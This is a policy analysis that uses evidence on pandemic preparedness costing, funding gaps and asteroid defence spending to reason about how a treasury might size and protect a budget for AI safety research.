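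### How planners build a pandemic budget

In January 2021 the G20, a group of large economies, asked a panel of mostly economic and financial experts how to pay for protection against future pandemics. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) lists the capacities the world lacks, such as laboratories that can identify a new virus, and estimates the cost of filling the gaps. The panel relied mainly on two studies, by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the consultancy McKinsey:

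| Extra public spending over five years ($ billion, rounded) | From WHO's study | From McKinsey's study | Panel's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting new diseases | 53 | 94 | 74 |
| Strengthening health systems | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Supplying vaccines, treatments and tests | 19 | 34 | 34 |
| **Total** | **131** | **194** | **171** |

The panel's figures are about midway between the two studies for the first two gaps and match the higher study for the third. They total $34 billion a year. National budgets would cover a little over half, and the panel asked for at least $15 billion a year in new international funding.

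Other judgements affect the total. The panel assumed that 60% of ten years' spending would come in the first five, and it discarded WHO's figure for rich countries because it was so far from other estimates. It also left out basic research, drug-resistant infections and general improvements to health systems. WHO put the cost of those improvements at $555 billion over five years, more than three times the panel's total.

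A year later, the WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) estimated the need at $31.1 billion a year and called this consistent with the panel's figure. This is weak confirmation, because WHO and the World Bank started from the panel's costing and the same McKinsey study. They also cite a review of earlier costings, which ranged from less than $1 per person a year for a short list of capacities to $3 to $5 for a full one. *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (2024), a review of 60 articles, found no formal definition of preparedness, so nobody can measure the shortfall accurately.

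Pandemic planners have an agreed standard. WHO publishes benchmarks in 18 technical areas, based on rules that countries have accepted, and a government can estimate what it would cost to raise its own capacities to those benchmarks. Kenya's plan came to $4.35 per person in yearly running costs, and Nigeria's to $2.95. AI has no such standard, which is why the two American plans for an AI testing centre could differ so much.

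The panel concedes that existing measures of preparedness were not very useful for predicting how well individual countries coped with Covid. If that is true for pandemics, which have a long history, a treasury should be even more cautious about assuming that a well-staffed AI institute has reduced the risk from AI.

### Comparing the cost with the average loss

The fair way to judge the panel's proposed extra spending of $34 billion a year is to compare it with the average yearly loss from pandemics, which is the cost of a pandemic multiplied by the chance of one each year. The panel's headline argument instead uses the full cost of one pandemic. It estimated that Covid had cost governments $10 trillion by March 2021, about 300 times the proposed yearly spending. That ratio doesn't show that the spending is worthwhile, since a house is also worth hundreds of times its yearly insurance premium,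 whether or not the insurance is good value.

Shulman and Thornley put the observed frequency of pandemics as bad as Covid at about one a century. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that helped with the panel's work, saw a significant risk of another within 15 years. The table shows the share of the loss that the $34 billion would have to prevent if such pandemics came once a century or once every 15 years. It uses either the panel's figure for governments' costs or the $22 trillion of lost output that the International Monetary Fund projected by 2025:

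| Frequency | Loss counted | Average yearly loss | Share that $34 billion a year must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | Governments' costs | $100 billion | 34% |
| Once in 100 years | Lost output | $220 billion | 15% |
| Once in 15 years | Governments' costs | $670 billion | 5% |
| Once in 15 years | Lost output | $1,470 billion | 2% |

None of these rows includes the value of the lives lost, so the case for spending is stronger than these figures show. Still, the required share varies 15-fold, even though all the rows concern the same well-studied danger.

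The panel had no measurement of the share of losses its proposals would prevent. In one calculation, it assumed they would halve both the chance of a pandemic and the cost of any that still happened, which would cut the average loss by 75%. That is enough in every row, but it is an assumption, like the treasury's 0.6% for AI research.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar check for the United States. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the country $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 0.8%, is worth 0.2% of that, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on their list would cost about $30 billion a year, so they narrowly pass. If the measures cut the chance by only 0.1 points, they would be worth $16 billion a year and would fail on this test alone. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.2 points is easily achievable. The $16 trillion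 estimate is also probably too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million.

This check has the great advantage of not requiring a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. A government could apply it to AI by asking whether safety research would pay for itself by preventing ordinary harms. Suppose AI-enabled cyberattacks cost a country £5 billion a year. A £250 million programme that prevented 5% of the damage would break even, and any protection against catastrophe would be an added benefit. Research on misuse would do better under this test, though, because the test would leave out most of the value of work on systems that conceal their aims.

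### Paying for factories before the disease exists

The strongest numbers in the panel's report are for vaccine factories and come from the Accelerating Health Technologies group, a team of economists and statisticians that includes panel member Michael Kremer. The group recommends spending $60 billion in advance on factories and supplies, and about $2 billion a year to keep them ready.

The group would pay for enough capacity to vaccinate 80% of the world with each of four vaccine candidates, knowing that much of it would go to vaccines nobody uses. It wants this much capacity because most candidates fail. Manufacturers need months to convert a factory from one vaccine to another, so they have to start before trials show which candidate works.

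The group expects this capacity to be worth $1.6 trillion in a pandemic, compared with making no further preparations. It would cost about $80 billion over ten years, so it pays for itself if the chance of a pandemic in that time is above 5%. If pandemics happen once a century on average, the chance is nearly 10%. Even so, the panel budgeted only about half as much for all vaccines, treatments and tests as the group wanted for vaccines alone.

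Some of this reasoning applies to AI safety, where it can also make sense to fund several approaches at once. But vaccine makers know what a successful product looks like and how to test it, while researchers trying to align a highly capable AI system may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

### Money requested and money pledged

The panel proposed a new global fund of $10 billion a year. The World Bank now hosts a much smaller one, the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and staff. According to The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025), the fund had pledges for half of the $2 billion it was trying to raise for its next two financial years. Two-thirds of the pledged money was to come from the United States, and it was uncertain whether the US would pay.

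| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Total extra need, according to the G20 panel | 34 |
| Extra international money needed, according to the G20 panel | at least 15 |
| Extra international money needed, according to WHO and the World Bank | at least 10.5 |
| Global fund that the G20 panel proposed | 10 |
| Pandemic Fund's target in 2025 | 1 |
| Pledges to the Pandemic Fund in 2025 | 0.5 |
| The same pledges without the United States | 0.17 |

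Four years after the panel's report, governments had pledged about a twentieth of what the panel wanted for a global fund. The Pandemic Fund isn't the only source of money, but *Closing the Deal* (2025), the National Academy of Medicine's follow-up to the panel's work, reports that foreign aid was falling dramatically and that security budgets and private investors had not filled the gap.

Domestic spending is harder to trace because national health accounts don't list preparedness separately. WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness took between 1% and 3% of government health spending. In poorer countries that came to between $1.2 billion and $3.7 billion a year, against a need of $16.2 billion. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for protection against biological threats, and Shulman and Thornley based more than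 half of their pandemic costs on that request. A treasury that compares its AI budget with this figure is therefore using the amount officials asked for rather than the amount appropriated.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel counts a major international outbreak every four or five years in the two decades before Covid, including SARS, swine flu and MERS. It says pandemic preparedness was underfunded for a long time despite these warnings, because preparation competes with urgent needs, its benefits are uncertain and partly go to other countries, and each government can wait for another to pay.

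Money raised after an outbreak starts often arrives too late. The Jordan Times reports that a month after WHO declared Covid an international emergency, WHO and United Nations emergency funds had allocated only $23.9 million. After three months, a $6.71 billion United Nations response plan had received 5% of its funding. A government that starts raising money only after AI progress suddenly accelerates could lose a similar amount of time.

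### Keeping the money when the fear has gone

Health planners have proposed several ways to make funding last, and some would suit AI. The G20 panel wanted governments to agree in advance on each country's share of the cost, instead of relying on donations. The National Academy of Medicine proposes spending targets of 0.1–0.2% of GDP for every country and, for richer ones, 0.5–1% of defence budgets. It also wants an annual public record of which countries are meeting the targets, because ministers risk little by making cuts that nobody can see.

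The panel also proposed emergency loans that would become available automatically, for example when WHO declares an international emergency. These would work like the treasury's triggers, with an outside body deciding when the conditions are met. AI has no equivalent of WHO, so a government would have to choose who decides.

Another tool is the advance purchase commitment, in which a buyer agrees to pay for a product before it is ready. During a pandemic, poorer countries could borrow from development banks to order vaccines before regulators approve them. A panel of health and economic experts would recommend which vaccines to buy, and donors would share the losses if those vaccines failed. For AI safety, a treasury could promise £50 million to the first team whose method finds 90% of the hidden backdoors in a set of models the team has never seen. Unlike a grant, this costs nothing if nobody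 succeeds. But teams without savings couldn't afford to compete, and the promise only works for problems where success can be tested.

Equipment and skills also decay when nobody uses them. The National Academy of Medicine recommends one or two exercises a year in each region, with factories making real products that they can sell. An AI emergency team could similarly stay in practice by testing new models every month.

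The Academy's most unusual proposal is a fund to compensate countries for the economic damage they suffer when they quickly report an outbreak. AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet, since a company that reports a dangerous incident may lose customers and attract investigators. Paying companies to report incidents would be hard to defend politically, but lighter penalties for those that report promptly might have some of the same effect.

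Most of these are still proposals, so there is little evidence of how well they would withstand a finance minister's efforts to cut spending.

### Is Covid a guide to how much to spend on AI?

Jones opens his case for spending heavily to reduce AI risk with a comparison to Covid. The United States lost about 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

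The comparison shows that a rich country will accept large losses to save lives, but it is a poor guide to a research budget. The 4% was mostly lost output rather than money a government chose to spend. It was also the cost of responding to a disease that had already arrived. People could see the deaths and could lower their own risk by staying at home, whereas nobody can avoid a future AI catastrophe that way.

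Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Judging this requires knowing how many deaths the lost activity prevented, but the 0.3% measures the risk of death, not how much the lost activity reduced it. On Jones's figures of $85,000 of GDP per person and $10 million per life, losing 4% of GDP for one year costs each person $3,400. That loss was worthwhile only if it cut the average person's risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000.

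Jones also cites his earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which found that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. This figure is the value of removing the danger entirely, which no available measure would have done for Covid and no research programme is likely to do for AI.

Preparedness spending is a closer match for AI safety research than the cost of lockdowns. Suppose the hypothetical country produces £3 trillion a year, about as much as Britain. Losing 4% of that once would cost £120 billion, or £12 billion a year over a decade. The National Academy of Medicine's preparedness target would come to £3 billion to £6 billion a year. Most of this would pay for things like laboratories and health workers. In the G20 panel's two source estimates, research on vaccines, treatments and tests is 6% or 7% of the total. The same share of the Academy's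 target would be about £180 million to £400 million a year.

The treasury's £250 million option is inside that range, but ministers shouldn't give that much weight. The panel left out basic research, which much of alignment resembles, and counted some other research as part of surveillance. A benchmark from another danger also has the same weakness as one from another country, because using either means assuming that somebody else chose the right amount.

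### The treasury's two dangers side by side

A direct comparison of expected deaths is more informative. If a Covid-scale pandemic would kill 0.3% of the hypothetical country's 70 million people, that is 210,000 deaths. At one pandemic a century, the country should expect 21,000 deaths over ten years, which the treasury values at £42 billion. It can set this beside its estimates for AI:

| Danger over ten years | Expected deaths | Value of removing all the risk |
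|---|---|---|
| AI, slow future | 700 | £1.4 billion |
| Covid-scale pandemic | 21,000 | £42 billion |
| AI, middle future | 70,000 | £140 billion |
| AI, fast future | 1.4 million | £2.8 trillion |

Ordinary pandemics are 30 times as dangerous as AI if AI levels off, but in the fast future AI is nearly 70 times as dangerous as pandemics. The treasury can be fairly confident that the pandemic row is correct to within a factor of ten, but it has no comparable record for any of the AI rows.

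The share of the risk that funding can remove matters just as much. If a pandemic programme removed 20% of the risk, as Shulman and Thornley assume in their check, the lives saved would be worth £8.4 billion over the decade. The £250 million AI programme, which removes 0.6% of the AI risk, would save lives worth £0.84 billion in the middle future and £16.8 billion in the fast one. Pandemic preparation could therefore save far more lives than AI research even in a future where AI is the greater danger.

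It would also cost more. At the bottom of the Academy's target, the treasury would spend £30 billion over ten years. The expected cost of a Covid-scale pandemic over that time, including lost output, is only £54 billion, so the spending would have to prevent 56% of it to break even. If such pandemics came every 15 years, the spending would need to prevent only about 8% of the expected cost. Preparation also protects against worse pandemics and improves everyday health care, which this calculation leaves out. But a minister who rejects AI research for failing a strict cost-benefit test should notice that the Academy's target for pandemic spending might fail it too.

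### Where the comparison breaks down

People can use past pandemics as evidence when they argue about how often natural pandemics occur, but AI catastrophes have no observed frequency. Estimates of one pandemic a century and one every 15 years differ by a factor of about seven, while the estimates of the treasury's two AI advisers differ by a factor of 100. Pandemics also have known countermeasures, whereas no remedy for an AI catastrophe has been proven. Scientists had effective Covid vaccines within a year, and engineers can measure how many doses a factory makes.

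Engineered pandemics are a harder case. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate of a 3% chance that one causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and forecasts on Metaculus that imply a 7.6% chance that one helps cut the world's population by at least 10% by 2100. These estimates are judgements, like forecasts of AI catastrophe, and no historical record supports them. Governments can prepare for engineered diseases without agreeing on these probabilities because early detection, protective equipment and fast vaccine production also work against natural diseases. Few measures against a misaligned AI system are as reliably useful for another purpose.

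Research can add to the danger in both fields. Some scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them, and the G20 panel wanted governments to review the rules for this work. The panel also mentioned a 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a British laboratory. A safety technique that speeds up AI development poses a similar problem, although a laboratory can contain a virus more easily than a company can keep a useful idea from its competitors.

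### Britain's AI biosecurity programme

In Britain, the budgets for AI safety and pandemic preparedness now overlap. HM Treasury allocated £100 million of the £165 million biosecurity programme of October 2026 to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and the other £65 million to disease surveillance and to vaccines and treatments for priority pathogens.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats. Its first projects will try to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence laboratories, and with the medicines regulator.

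The government says the lab has up to £300 million in backing, but two-thirds comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as computing, model credits, access and technical help. The lab can't use model credits to pay a virologist, and credits with a list price of £100 million may cost the company much less to provide. An official comparing the lab with other programmes should start from the £100 million in public money and value the rest at what the lab would otherwise have paid for it.

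Most of the lab's early work applies AI to biology and wouldn't make any AI system safer, but it would limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen. If ministers count the whole programme as AI safety, the funding they announced for safety research in October rises from the AI Security Institute's £120 million to £285 million, without any extra work on alignment or control.

The hypothetical treasury can avoid this confusion by counting the cost once and the benefits for both AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Suppose it funds a £165 million programme of the same kind, and that biological attacks make up a fifth of the AI danger in the middle future, or £28 billion. The programme would break even by preventing either 0.6% of that danger or 0.4% of the £42 billion in harm expected from natural pandemics. If both benefits are counted, it needs to prevent only about 0.24% of the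 combined £70 billion. If the health and AI departments each judged the programme only on their own share of the benefits, both might reject it even though it was worth funding.

Shared programmes are therefore sensible to fund early when a government can't settle its forecasts of AI. But they also make it easy to look active on AI safety while leaving the hardest research unfunded, so the accounts should show spending on alignment, control and model testing separately.

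### What asteroid spending reveals

Chevalier compares AI with asteroid impacts, whose odds are better known than a pandemic's. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path. If governments value preventing extinction as highly as Jones's method implies, their spending on asteroid defense should reflect that value.

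Chevalier's estimate works as follows:

1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid collision that destroys the United States or much of it is about 2.4 in a million.
2. American efforts have roughly halved that chance, which removes a risk of 12 in a million over ten years.
3. In a population of 340 million, this saves about 4,000 lives on average.
4. The work cost about $3 billion at most, or about $0.75 million per life.

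The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, ten times as much. European spending per person is about half the American level, and other countries spend almost nothing.

The $0.75 million figure is probably too low. About two-fifths of the risk in the first step comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation treats them as killing everyone in the country. Excluding these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life. But Chevalier thinks the reduction in risk is permanent, and counting more than ten years of protection would lower the figure again.

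A deeper problem is that a low price doesn't show that the buyer places a low value on the product. If a £20 smoke alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving its owner's life, the owner has paid £200,000 per life saved, but might have been willing to pay far more. Asteroid spending would reveal a low value of life only if Congress had refused to buy more protection at a similar price. To deal with this, Chevalier assumes that each extra dollar would achieve as much as the last, but acknowledges that this may be wrong.

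The history of NASA's asteroid programme is better evidence. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of the nearby asteroids 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money for the search. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. Yet in a 2023 survey, just 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't do this work at all. People can sincerely support protection against a remote danger without pressing politicians to pay for it.

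Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because the public can't easily judge whether spending is adequate when experts disagree about the risk. In September 2025 she noted that Congress and the president were maintaining funding for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. The American AI testing centre kept its $10 million, but the country was spending about 30 times as much on asteroid defence.

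The size of a budget is not good evidence of what protection is worth. Asteroid defence went without serious funding for a decade, even though the odds of an impact could be measured, a workable remedy existed and public support was broad. Better forecasts of AI might improve the treasury's decision, but they won't necessarily lead anyone to pay for AI safety.
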